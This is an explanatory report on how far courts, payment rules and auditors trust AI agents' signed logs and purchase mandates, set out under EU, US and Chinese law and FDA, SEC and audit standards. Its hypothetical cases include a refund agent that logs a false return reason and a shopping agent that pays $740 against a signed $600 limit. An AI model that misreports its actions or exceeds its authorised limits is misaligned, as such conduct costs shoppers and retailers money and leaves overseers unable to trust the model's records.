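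The Regulation reserves the term "signature" for people. Companies use electronic seals, so the retailer's logging key would produce a seal. The difference matters because the two have different effects:

| Service | Effect when qualified | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic signature | Same legal effect as a handwritten signature | 25(2) |
| Electronic seal | Presumption that the data is intact and its stated origin correct | 35(2) |
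| Timestamp | Presumption that the date and time are accurate and the data is intact | 41(2) |
| Electronic archive | Presumption of the data's integrity and origin while the provider preserves it | 45i(2) |
| Electronic ledger | Presumption that records are intact and in a unique and accurate chronological order | 45k(2) |

The 2024 amendment added the last two services. It defines an electronic ledger broadly, as a sequence of data records that ensures their integrity and accurate chronological order. A hash-chained agent log could fit that definition. But under Article 45l, one or more qualified providers must create and manage a qualified ledger. The ledger must also establish the origin of its records and make any later change immediately detectable. A log that the retailer manages itself would not qualify, and neither would a record on Bitcoin, which no qualified provider manages.

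A court can't refuse to consider a signature, seal, timestamp or ledger solely because it is electronic or unqualified. The court can still give the record little weight for other reasons, and the party relying on it has to prove whatever a qualified service would have let the court presume.

For the refund entry, a qualified timestamp would probably be the best value. If a provider had stamped the entry's hash at 14:04 on 12 November, a court would presume that the time was right and that nobody had changed the data since. Someone who claimed that the retailer had invented the entry in January would have to rebut that presumption. But the timestamp would not show that "return within 30 days" was true, or that the retailer had submitted every entry. A qualified ledger puts the records it contains in a reliable order, but it doesn't establish that the harness recorded every refund either.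 People wrongly took Horizon's unbroken record numbers to mean that its records were complete.

The retailer's seal, qualified or not, covers text naming the supervisor as the approver, but the supervisor has signed nothing. If the supervisor had used a qualified signature for each approval, Article 25(2) would have given each signature the same legal effect as a handwritten one. The Regulation leaves most of the consequences to national law. Germany's Code of Civil Procedure, for example, treats a declaration with a verified qualified signature as apparently genuine unless facts raise serious doubt that the person responsible made it. Banks and their customers have disputed for decades whether a valid signature should bind someone who says another person used their key.

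Few retailers would ask a shift supervisor to make a qualified signature several hundred times a day. If they did, the supervisor might sign as quickly as they had pressed "approve". The court would then have excellent evidence that the supervisor authorised each refund, but no more reason than before to believe that they had read what they were signing.

Article 13 of the Regulation also makes a trust service provider liable for damage it causes intentionally or negligently by breaching its obligations. If the provider is qualified, the court presumes intention or negligence unless the provider proves otherwise. A provider that carelessly put the wrong time on the refund entry might therefore have to pay for the resulting loss, but it would not be liable for accurately stamping a record of a bad decision.

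### What each system leaves to be argued

In all three systems, the retailer can use cryptography to answer an allegation that somebody changed the entry later. The systems differ in how much else the retailer must prove and in what happens when the supplier raises a doubt.

| What the supplier disputes | US federal courts | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changed the entry later | A certificate can get the entry admitted; the jury weighs the evidence | The court may presume no change after blockchain storage | The court presumes integrity if a qualified seal, timestamp, archive or ledger covers the entry |
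| The entry has the wrong date | The retailer needs evidence | The retailer needs evidence, such as a trusted timestamp | The court presumes the date correct if the timestamp is qualified |
| The entry was false when the harness wrote it | Open | Open, and the retailer may have to explain how its system made the entry | Open |
| The log leaves out other refunds | Open | Open | Open |
| The supervisor didn't approve the refund | Open | Open | Open, though a qualified signature by the supervisor would be strong evidence |

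EU law gives the retailer the most certainty before a dispute begins, because the retailer can buy a qualified timestamp and know what a court will presume. US law gives the least certainty, though it lets the retailer use almost any sensible method of proof. It also gives litigants broad powers to demand each other's documents before trial. The supplier could request the order-lookup results that the retailer's log omits, and in a large case this may help the supplier more than any rule about signatures.

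China's Article 18 comes closest to providing what the subpostmasters lacked. Somebody else held the system's fault records, and the subpostmasters could say little more than that the figures were wrong. Under Article 18, if a party explains why the data is doubtful, the court can require the other side to explain how its system produced the record. But the judge doesn't have to require that explanation, and the objector must know enough to give a reason. A customer who has never seen the retailer's log would find that hard, but the model's supplier could give a reason as soon as it saw the lens cap's delivery date in its own copy of the model's traffic.

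## Disputed payments, from bank cards to AI agents

In many bank disputes, the bank's log shows that someone used the customer's card and PIN at a cash machine, and the customer says it was somebody else. The customer is in much the same position as a supervisor who denies approving a refund. Payment law has specific rules about who must prove what in these disputes and who bears the loss, so it shows more clearly than general evidence law how much weight an electronic record carries against the person it names.

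### Job v Halifax

Between 22 February and 1 March 2006, someone made eight withdrawals totalling £2,100 from Alain Job's account with Halifax, a British bank. Job said he had kept the card throughout and had never told anyone the PIN. The bank refused a refund, and in 2009 the case came before Judge Inglis in Nottingham County Court.

The chip on Job's card held a secret key. During a withdrawal, the chip used the key to compute a code for that transaction, and the bank's computers checked both the code and the PIN. A valid code was strong evidence that Job's card had taken part. But the code was not a digital signature, because the bank's systems could derive the same key.

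The bank kept the codes for 180 days and then destroyed them, although Job had already complained. At trial, it relied on a printout from its transaction log instead, which one of its employees had to interpret for the court. The bank argued that the log recorded chip transactions, that nobody knew of a successful attack on chip and PIN at cash machines, and that a real breach would have affected many more cards.

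Steven Murdoch, a Cambridge security researcher who gave expert evidence for Job, listed five ways in which the system could have recorded the withdrawals without Job's card. They included a mistake during the card's manufacture, a false report that the system had verified the chip, and an attack on the bank's authorization server. Murdoch accepted that such events were probably rare, but said their rarity among all withdrawals was the wrong measure because the court had to compare the possible explanations for a disputed withdrawal.

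Suppose, for example, that customers dispute three in every million withdrawals, one that the system recorded wrongly and two that they or their relatives really made. The system is right 99.9999% of the time, but it is at fault in a third of the disputes. Nobody at the trial could give real figures for either kind of dispute. Inglis thought that Murdoch was avoiding the comparison, and also said that a bank might need better statistics as part of its case elsewhere.

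Inglis found for the bank, relying on the lack of known attacks and on the circumstances of the withdrawals. Job regularly used both cash machines, which were near his home, and the withdrawals stopped just before he reported them. Inglis concluded that Job had made the withdrawals, had authorised someone else to make them, or had been grossly negligent with the card and PIN, but did not decide which. Job was also ordered to pay £15,000 towards the bank's costs.

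The bank had the burden of proof, which British banks had formally accepted in 1993 when a large group of customers sued them. It met that burden with a log, an employee's reading of the log and some circumstantial evidence. Inglis warned that another court might hold the destruction of the codes against a bank, and that courts should be careful about assuming that a computer works properly. He stressed that his decision had no wider significance.

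### What "PIN verified" meant

In 2010, *Chip and PIN is Broken*, by Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues, demonstrated a flaw that let a criminal use a stolen card without knowing its PIN. This made it harder for banks to argue that nobody had broken chip and PIN. The researchers explained in Finextra's *Reliability of Chip and PIN evidence in banking disputes* that a shop receipt marked "PIN verified" was unreliable evidence, because the same words would appear if the criminal had entered the wrong PIN.

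This doesn't show that Job was right, because the attack worked on purchases in shops, not on withdrawals from cash machines, and the criminal needed the genuine card. But a bank could have used such a receipt to accuse a theft victim of being careless with the PIN. The record would have passed any integrity check because nobody had altered it, but its words didn't mean what banks and courts took them to mean. The approver field in an agent log could be misread in the same way.

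### Who has to prove authorization

If a customer denies authorising a payment, Article 72 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), adopted in 2015, requires the bank to prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and entered it in the accounts. The bank must also prove that no technical breakdown or other fault in its service affected the payment. Even then, its record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment, or acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank must provide supporting evidence of fraud or gross negligence.

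The article depends on the difference between authentication and authorization. A bank authenticates a payment by checking things such as the card, PIN or fingerprint, while a customer authorizes it by consenting. A thief who has watched someone enter a PIN can pass the bank's checks without the customer's consent.

If the customer did not authorise the payment, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost or stolen card, and all of it if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The words "not necessarily" still allow a court to find a record convincing. Job might well have lost under Article 72 too, because Inglis relied on the circumstances as well as the log.

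The UK kept similar rules after leaving the EU. Under these rules, customers usually consent to a payment when they authenticate it, so someone who approves a payment with a fingerprint is ordinarily bound by it, even if an AI system chose the goods and filled the basket (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026).

A new Payment Services Regulation (PSR) will replace most of PSD2's rules on payments. The European Commission's 2023 proposal kept the principle that a recorded use of a card does not necessarily prove authorization. The Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). The European Parliament must now approve the Regulation before it is signed and published. Most of it will apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, so autumn 2028 is about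 the earliest possible date. Until then, Article 72 of PSD2 governs disputes over agents' payments in the EU.

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. If a consumer's liability for a transfer is in dispute, the bank must prove that the consumer authorised it or that the Act's conditions for holding the consumer liable for an unauthorised transfer are met. That liability is limited to $50 if the consumer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it, but it can be much larger after a long delay. A different Act covers credit cards, and it also puts the burden of proof on the card issuer and limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50.

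Under the Act, a bank can use any evidence that persuades the court, including its logs. It doesn't have to produce camera footage of the customer or return the money, although iTnews' *Chip-and-PIN security goes on trial* reported before Job's trial that American banks did. But a court can believe the customer instead. In Judd v Citibank (1980), a New York judge accepted a customer's word over the bank's computer printouts of $800 in withdrawals.

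The Act protects consumers much less when someone they gave access to misuses it. Under Regulation E, which implements the Act, a transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. The official commentary adds that if a consumer lends someone a card and the borrower spends more than agreed, the consumer is liable unless they had told the bank to stop accepting transfers by that person. FBT Gibbons' *The payment infrastructure layer* points out that an AI agent's mistakes may go unprotected for the same reason. If an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price, the purchase may count as authorised because the consumer gave the agent access to the account.

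Businesses can have even less protection for wire transfers. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a bank and its business customer agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order that passes can bind the business even if nobody there authorised it. The business can avoid liability by proving that the fraudster did not gain access through its staff or systems. This rule comes fairly close to what cryptographers mean by non-repudiation, but it results from a statute and an agreement about who bears the risk.

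### When software makes the contract

Payment law governs whether a bank can debit the shopper's account, but contract law determines whether the shopper owes the shop anything. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999. Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was "the act of the person". A party can prove this in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure identifies the signer. UETA contains no presumption that the owner of a key used it, so a court weighs a good signature scheme as evidence.

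UETA also provides for software that acts without supervision. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action or respond to electronic records without review by a person. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or had read the terms. A shopper therefore can't get out of a purchase just by saying that their agent made it and they never saw it.

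The official comment on section 9 gives the example of a business that programs a computer to order goods when its inventory data meets certain parameters. The order counts as the business's own act. The comment doesn't cover orders outside those parameters, which conventional software rarely places but a language model might. With a human agent, a court would ask whether the agent had authority to place the order, or whether the shopper had led the shop to believe the agent did. It is less clear how those rules apply to a program, which the law generally treats as a tool.

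UETA also has a rule that protects people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. For example, a person who types 100 instead of 10 into a shop's ordering system can sometimes cancel the order if the system gave them no chance to correct the number. The rule was not written for shoppers whose own agents make the mistake, so they have to rely on the general law of mistake or their contract with the agent's supplier.

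Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that regulators could also get involved. If an agent's mistakes often harm customers, a state attorney general might investigate its supplier for unfair or deceptive practices.

### Signed mandates for agent purchases

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give everyone involved in an agent's purchase evidence of what the shopper had authorised. A "mandate" is a signed record of that authorization. Suppose a shopper asks an agent for "a good portrait lens for my camera" and is willing to spend up to $600 at either of two named shops within 48 hours. Under the current version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase works like this if the shopper won't be present for the final step:

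1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate limits what it can buy, and the payment mandate limits how it can pay.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by conventional software instead of a language model, shows the limits to the shopper and obtains a signature. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key.
3. When the agent finds a lens, the shop signs a checkout that lists the item and the price.
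4. The agent signs "closed" checkout and payment mandates for this purchase. Each one contains a hash that ties it to the shop's checkout.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate against the shopper's limits and releases a payment credential. The card network may run the same check.
6. The shop checks the checkout mandate against the shopper's limits and takes the payment.
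7. The shop and its payment processor return receipts that show whether they accepted or rejected the mandates.

If the shopper is present, they see the final item and price on the trusted surface and approve the closed mandates directly.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google, keeps similar evidence in a chain of signed layers. Legal Context Protocol gives their contents and typical lifetimes:

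| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The card issuer | A link between the consumer and the card | About a year |
| Intent | The consumer | The final purchase, or limits for the agent | About 15 minutes for a final purchase; 24 hours to 30 days for limits |
| Action | The agent, if it acts alone | What the agent bought and how it paid | About 5 minutes |

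A verifier follows the chain from the card issuer to the consumer to the agent, then checks whether the purchase stayed within the limits. AgentLair (2026) lists eight types of limit, including allowed shops, price ranges, total budgets and restrictions on repeat purchases. Both systems also use selective disclosure, which lets the agent show each verifier only the parts of a mandate that the verifier needs. For example, a shop can check that it is on the consumer's list of allowed shops without learning about the rest of the consumer's finances.

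AP2 and Verifiable Intent are meant to work together. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, says AP2 is used to define and communicate consent, and Verifiable Intent to prove it.

### What changed in 2026

AP2's first version focused on purchases that the shopper approved in person. Its "cart mandate" recorded the final basket, while an "intent mandate" was meant for purchases made in the shopper's absence, which the designers planned to support fully later. Version 0.2 replaced these with the open and closed mandates, and Google presented unattended payments as the main addition. Mastercard published Verifiable Intent in March 2026. In April, Google and Mastercard contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, which said it would use them to develop common standards (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

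Visa changed its rules in the same month, with a new framework that *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates to 18 April. According to FBT Gibbons, the rules now require identity verification and a special payment token for agent transactions, but Mastercard's public transaction rules still didn't mention agents. By July, agents were making real purchases from European shops under a Visa programme. More than 30 card issuers and four merchants took part, according to TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*.

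PSD2 poses a legal problem for unattended purchases in the EU. It generally requires the authentication of an online payment to be specific to an amount and a payee, but the shopper signs an open mandate before knowing either. Visa states that the passkeys in its European programme support compliance with the authentication rules. The Verifiable Intent project treats both regulatory compliance and dispute resolution as out of scope, according to its description, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent*.

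### Tracing a breach to one party

Signed mandates have an advantage over the refund agent's log because they turn part of the shopper's request into rules that conventional software can check. For example, software can establish that a $740 price exceeds a $600 limit without anyone needing to understand a language model. A signed price limit serves the same purpose, on a much smaller scale, as the reference program that PeerReview used to expose faulty computers.

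Several parties also sign and keep parts of the record. The shop signs the price, the shopper signs the limits, and the agent signs the purchase. The credential provider and the payment processor can keep copies of the payment mandate. If these firms are independent, none of them can quietly rewrite the whole transaction, and a mismatch will often identify the one responsible:

| What the records show | Who departed from the rules |
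|---|---|
| The agent signed for $740, and the credential provider rejected it | The agent |
| The agent signed for $740, and the credential provider accepted it | The agent and the credential provider |
| The agent signed for $580, but the shop charged $740 | The shop or its payment processor |
| The agent used a shop outside the signed list, and that shop accepted the mandate | The agent and the shop |

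In the best case, a verifier refuses the payment and no loss occurs. Even a criminal who took control of the agent couldn't spend $5,000 at an unknown shop unless the verifiers failed. Fourez (2026), writing for Mastercard in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, argues that consumers, merchants and card issuers would all have the same proof of what the consumer authorised. A shop with that proof would be in a much stronger position against a customer who falsely denied the purchase.

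This advantage depends on keeping the roles separate, but AP2 allows one company to play several or all of them. If the agent's supplier also ran the trusted surface and the wallet, it would write most of the shopper's side of the record. AP2 also lets verifiers accept mandates from a list of trusted agent providers instead of requiring a credential that belongs to the user. Such a mandate shows that the provider vouched for the shopper's consent, which is weaker evidence than a signature from the shopper's own device.

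Verifiers cannot check the consent itself. According to AP2's *Agent Authorization*, when a shopper has a credential, the verifier trusts the credential's issuer to ensure that the trusted surface obtains proper consent before creating a mandate. The agent also drafts the limits that the shopper approves. If the shopper said "$600 including delivery" but the agent wrote "$600 plus delivery", the shopper could sign the agent's mistake without noticing it.

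AP2 calls the combined mandates and receipts a "non-repudiable picture of the transaction", but leaves the procedure for resolving disputes out of scope. Its earlier specification included a table meant to outline how liability could be allocated. The table listed the evidence for each kind of dispute but not who would pay, and the text said that each payment network would set its own binding rules.

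### The agent pays $740

Suppose the shopper is in the United States and uses a Visa debit card. The agent finds a suitable lens and tries to pay $740, $140 above the limit. Under AP2, the credential provider should reject the payment mandate. If the payment goes through anyway, the records would show that the agent exceeded its authority and that the credential provider failed to stop it. The shop may have done nothing wrong, since the agent might have had no reason to show it the price limit.

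Visa's rules are less favourable to the shopper than this evidence suggests. TinyFish quotes a clause that makes cardholders responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". But the rules also require defined payment instructions, and Visa describes checking each request for a payment credential against the instructions the user authenticated. The shopper could reasonably argue that no instruction for $740 existed.

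Neither Visa nor Mastercard has a public dispute code for an agent's mistake, so the shopper's bank would also have to fit the complaint into an existing category. The bank might treat the payment as an ordinary unauthorised online purchase. The shop could then lose the $740 even though the agent and the credential provider were at fault.

US law is unsettled here. The bank could compare the agent to someone who borrowed a card and overspent, which would make the shopper liable for the full amount. The shopper could reply, with good reason, that the payment system received the signed $600 limit before the money moved, whereas a bank knows nothing about a private agreement between a cardholder and a relative. It is also unclear whether the software, or the company that runs it, would count as a "person" under Regulation E. Either way, Visa's clause can't take away the shopper's rights under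 the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which prohibits agreements that waive them.

A shopper in the EU would have a stronger claim. Under PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and this shopper consented to no more than $600. The bank would probably have to refund the payment and then try to recover the money from the credential provider or the agent's supplier. The signed mandate would be very useful in the bank's dispute with them.

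American Express has promised to cover this kind of mistake for US cardholders, though its page *The next generation of commerce* still describes the protection as coming in the future. The agent must be registered and must have sent American Express the purchase intent that the customer authenticated, and the customer must first try to return the goods. American Express would then cover the full transaction and other reasonable charges caused by the error. In an interview with Digital Commerce 360 (2026), a company executive said the industry had not yet worked out how to handle purchases in which only the agent made an error.

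### The lens does not fit

Suppose the agent buys a $580 lens from one of the two named shops, but the lens doesn't fit the shopper's camera. The price, shop and date all satisfy the limits, so every check passes. The signed records prove that the agent stayed within its mandate, which helps the shop and the agent's supplier more than the shopper.

If the mandate had specified the lens mount, the shop's software could have compared it with the product and refused the sale. But a computer can't check "good", and it can't check "for my camera" unless the mandate identifies the camera. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* describes a similar problem with a flight. The agent booked the right route with an approved seller and stayed under budget. The ticket met every signed condition, but it was useless because it left one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags.

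The shopper would probably bear the loss under the card schemes' rules. The shop delivered the lens it described, so a complaint that it was not as described should fail. Visa's clause treats the purchase as the cardholder's own. American Express says it may reject claims based on subjective words such as "best" or "really nice", and "good" seems just as subjective.

Ordinary consumer law may be more useful than the mandate. EU consumers can return most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so a shopper there might lose only the return postage. In the United States, the refund would usually depend on the shop's returns policy. If the shop charged a 15% restocking fee, the shopper would lose $87 plus postage. Neither Regulation E nor Article 72 offers much help, because the shopper authorised a purchase of this kind.

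To recover the rest from the agent's supplier, the shopper would need to show that the agent had been told which camera it was, or should have asked. The mandate doesn't contain that evidence, but a record of the original conversation might. The supplier's terms could still exclude liability. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft protocol for disputes between agents, separates whether the cryptographic proof is valid from whether the parties fulfilled the contract. That is the right distinction for this case, though the draft is one author's proposal and isn't binding.

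The claim would be even weaker if the shopper had been present and approved the final checkout. AP2's first version treats a wrong item that the user approved as a separate kind of dispute, with the user's signature on the basket as the main evidence. An amateur photographer may not be able to tell from a product name on a phone screen that a lens won't fit, but the signature makes it much harder to blame the agent alone.

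### The shop is fake

In the third dispute, a fraudster sends the shopper a message saying one of the two shops has moved to a new website. The shopper adds the fake shop to the list and signs the mandate. The agent pays the fake shop $580, and no lens arrives. The signatures from the shopper, the fake shop and the agent are all valid, and every check passes because the fake shop is on the shopper's list.

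The shopper would do better to complain about the missing lens than to deny authorising the payment. Card schemes already let customers dispute purchases that never arrive, and this right doesn't depend on who chose the shop. The fake shop's bank would normally have to return the $580 and try to recover it from the fraudster. If the fraudster had disappeared, that bank would usually bear the loss. This result is sensible because the bank accepted the fake shop as a customer, and it would be the same without the mandate.

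A fraudster could make the dispute harder by shipping a worthless lens with a valid tracking number. The shopper would then have to prove what was in the box. The signed checkout would show what the shop had promised to sell, but not what it sent.

If the shopper relied on payment law instead, the outcome would depend on how the deception worked. Regulation E covers a transfer by a criminal who obtained someone's card or access details through fraud. Here, the criminal never had access to the account, and the shopper's own agent made the payment as instructed, so a US bank would have a good argument that the shopper authorised it. PSD2 raises a similar difficulty, because the shopper consented to the payment, though mistaken about the recipient. The Commission's proposal for the PSR would require refunds for some customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank, but it would not cover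 a fraudster posing as a camera shop.

The deception might also happen on the approval screen, if the trusted surface displayed the real shop's name while the mandate contained the fake shop's identifier. The shopper would then have a much stronger case, because they never agreed to pay that recipient. Responsibility should fall on the company that ran the screen or the issuer that vouched for it. To prove the mismatch, the shopper would need a separate record of what the screen displayed.

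### Payments that nobody can reverse

All three outcomes would change if the agent paid with a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. FBT Gibbons gives the example of x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent pay a website automatically. The payment settles at once and comes with no right to a chargeback. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, but they usually do so at the request of a court or the police, not a customer who received the wrong lens.

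The shopper could have the same signed limits and proof that the agent overspent by $140. But no card network would handle the complaint, and FBT Gibbons does not expect Regulation E to protect the payment. The shopper would have to find the responsible company and sue it.

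## Audit trails and sign-offs under financial audit and drug regulation

Payment law mostly decides who bears a loss after something has gone wrong. Regulators of American drug makers and stockbrokers step in much earlier, specifying which records the firms must keep, and can demand to see them even if nobody has complained. Financial auditors have decades of practice in judging how far to trust a company's own records and approvals. Almost all of these rules predate AI agents, but an agent log with a named approver raises many of the same problems.

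### Electronic signatures in drug making

eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) sets out when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will trust electronic records and signatures as much as paper ones. The rule, known as Part 11, covers records that other FDA regulations require, such as the results of laboratory tests a manufacturer runs before it sells a batch. The manufacturer's system must keep a secure, computer-generated audit trail with the date and time of every action that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier value, and the FDA can inspect and copy the trail.

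A Part 11 signature doesn't have to involve cryptography. A user name and password can be enough, but the company must first verify the person's identity and can never give the same signature to anyone else. The signed record must show the signer's name, the time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. The system must also link the signature to its record so that nobody can copy it onto another record by ordinary means.

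Someone who signs several records in one session must enter both a user name and a password for the first. Each later signature needs at least one component that only the signer can use, such as the password. Under this rule, the retailer's supervisor would have to type a password for each refund instead of pressing "approve". The supervisor would then find it harder to claim that a colleague had used the open session.

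Part 11 also has its own version of non-repudiation. A company's controls must ensure that a signer can't "readily repudiate the signed record as not genuine", a more modest aim than making denial impossible. The company must also certify to the FDA, with a handwritten signature, that it intends its electronic signatures to be as binding as handwritten ones. The FDA calls these certificates letters of non-repudiation agreement, and they rely on the company's promise to the regulator rather than on cryptography.

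The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), a non-binding guide to its manufacturing rules, uses "data integrity" to cover completeness, consistency and accuracy, which is much more than the absence of later changes. It recommends that the administrators who can alter files and settings be independent of the people responsible for the records' content, and that whoever reviews a record review its audit trail at the same time. If the rules require a review of the data before a batch goes on sale, the reviewer has to check the audit trail by then too.

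### Audit trails that failed

The FDA's *Ava Inc* (2026), a warning letter to an Illinois drug maker, describes a laboratory that had audit trails but little control over them. Staff shared one user name and password for the machines that tested products for impurities, so a login could not identify who had run a test. Analysts had administrator rights that let them change and delete data, and inspectors found deleted test sequences in a computer's recycle bin. The company had no written procedure for reviewing audit trails.

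The audit trail for another instrument showed no activity from 23 to 30 September 2025, but the laboratory's daily usage log showed that staff had tested drugs on it that week. Inspectors discovered the gap by comparing the two records. An analyst said the system often crashed, so the gap may have been accidental.

Analysts at Ava also ran "trial" tests on real samples. For one product, they got trial results outside the permitted range, tested again, and reported only the later result that passed. The company's written procedure called for trial runs on that type of machine and excluded them from the raw data. A log that recorded only an agent's completed actions would likewise omit its earlier attempts.

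*Laboratorios Jaloma S.A. de C.V* (2026), an FDA letter to a Mexican manufacturer, reports that the company had not switched on the audit trail for an instrument that tested ingredients. The dates on the instrument's data files were wrong, and some files were missing. A microbiologist had also recorded taking routine samples, but admitted when inspectors asked that nobody had taken them. A personal digital signature would have correctly identified the author of those records without showing that they were false.

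Both letters cite the FDA's manufacturing rules rather than Part 11. In 2003 the FDA said it would generally not enforce several Part 11 requirements, including the one on audit trails, while it reconsidered the rule. The 2018 guide still described that review as pending. The manufacturing rules require complete laboratory data and control over who can change records, so the FDA can act on a bad audit trail without relying on Part 11.

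### Unalterable storage or a complete audit trail

Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers the records of broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. From 1997, broker-dealers that kept these records electronically had to store them in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a guide for small firms, describes the alternative the SEC adopted in October 2022. A firm may now use an ordinary system if it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion and can recreate the original record.

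The SEC (2022) made the change partly because firms were keeping unalterable copies only to satisfy the rule, while running their businesses on other systems. SEC staff usually took records from those other systems because they were easier to search, and asked for the unalterable copy only when they suspected that someone had altered a record. This is a sensible way to use an unalterable copy, provided that somebody asks for it in a serious dispute, which the Post Office often did not do.

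Several industry groups wanted a rule requiring only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because it wanted a "specific and testable outcome": the firm must be able to produce a changed or deleted record in its original form.

Many signed agent logs would fail that test. If an employee changed "refunds-v14" to "refunds-v15", a signature or hash chain could reveal the change but not recover the original text, so the retailer would need to have kept the earlier version. But Rule 17a-4 doesn't require an outsider to hold a checkpoint, so it protects less well against a firm whose administrators can rewrite both the record and its trail.

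The audit-trail option also applies only to the final records that the rules require, not to drafts, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022). A firm must keep a trail for its daily record of purchases and sales, but not for each update during the day. A log built to the same standard could leave out most of what an agent did before it issued a refund.

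Under the text in the eCFR, firms that choose unalterable storage must also run a separate audit system that provides accountability for how records, and any changes to them, get into storage. That system can help show who stored a false record.

### Occurrence and completeness

Auditors of company accounts treat *occurrence* and *completeness* as separate questions, which are easy to confuse when relying on a signed log. Under ISA 315, the international standard on identifying risks in an audit, occurrence means that the recorded transactions happened and belong to the company, and completeness means that the company recorded every transaction it should have.

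Occurrence and completeness need tests that run in opposite directions. Suppose the retailer's log lists 1,000 refunds and the payment company's list has 1,012. To test occurrence, an auditor starts with entries in the log and looks for the matching payments. All 1,000 might match. To test completeness, the auditor starts with the payment company's list and looks for each payment in the log, which reveals the 12 refunds missing from it. The second-writer experiments compared records in both directions for the same reason.

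The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standards for audits of US-listed companies also cover how far auditors should trust the records they receive. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) explains that the reliability of evidence depends on its source and on the company's controls over it. An auditor who uses information produced by the company must evaluate whether it is good enough for the purpose, including whether it is accurate and complete. A log that the retailer writes and signs with its own key is still company-produced information.

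A signature helps more when it comes from someone other than the retailer. The retailer might download the payment company's list and pass it to the auditor, and could edit it first. Amendments that apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 specify how auditors should evaluate electronic information that reaches them this way. If the payment company had signed the list, the auditor could confirm in seconds that the retailer had not changed it. The auditor could then use software to match every refund in the year instead of a sample, and investigate any that don't match.

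Auditors also look for separation of duties. The person who authorises a payment should not also record it and control the money, because they could pay a false refund and hide it. At the retailer, one harness requests the refund, sends it to the payment system and writes the log. The supervisor's approval is meant to be independent, but it relies on the reason the agent gives. The retailer could restore some separation by having its finance team, rather than the team that runs the agent, hold the signing key and compare the log with the payment company's list. This wouldn't help if the two teams colluded.

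### What a sign-off proves

Companies often rely on a manager to review a report and sign it. The PCAOB's staff issued *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* in October 2013, after inspectors had found many weak audits of companies' internal controls. The alert warns auditors that confirming a reviewer's sign-off provides, by itself, little or no evidence that the review works.

The alert is staff guidance and creates no new rules, but the binding standard on auditing internal controls, now called AS 2201, supports the same conclusion. It ranks an auditor's tests by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking staff about a control, watching them perform it, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Checking for a signature is a limited form of inspecting documents.

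The alert directs auditors to what the reviewer actually did. Suppose the retailer's finance manager reviews the agent's refunds each month. The auditor would want to know what total the manager expected and why, how large a difference would prompt an investigation, and what happened when a difference was that large. The auditor would also check that the manager had the knowledge and authority to do the review, and that the refund report was complete and accurate.

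For example, the manager might expect refunds of $200,000, based on sales and past return rates, and investigate any difference above $20,000. If actual refunds came to $260,000, the manager should investigate the extra $60,000. The auditor would ask for notes of the investigation and evidence that someone had corrected the cause, perhaps the tool that returned the wrong purchase dates. With a threshold of $100,000, the manager could sign the report every month without ever investigating, and the signature would look the same as one given after an investigation.

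A monthly review would never catch a single $4,800 refund, so the retailer also relies on the supervisor's approvals. An auditor could test these by repeating the work, for example by looking up the real purchase dates for 50 approved refunds. If six broke the 30-day rule, the supervisor's check would be failing, even if every approval had a valid signature. Refused requests would be just as informative. If a supervisor had approved thousands of refunds and refused none, the agent might be excellent or the supervisor might not be checking, and the time spent on each request would help to show which.

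For the camera refund, an auditor would find the following:

| Audit test | What the signed entry offers | What the auditor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the entry? | A valid signature and hash chain | An outside checkpoint, or evidence that nobody misused the key |
| Did the refund happen? | The refund call | The payment company's record |
| Does the log contain every refund? | Nothing | The payment company's full list |
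| Was the reason true? | "Return within 30 days" | The sales record, which shows that it was false |
| Did the supervisor have authority? | A name and job title | The approval limits in force that day |
| Did the supervisor check the request? | An approval time | What they saw, what they compared it with, and what they did about doubtful requests |
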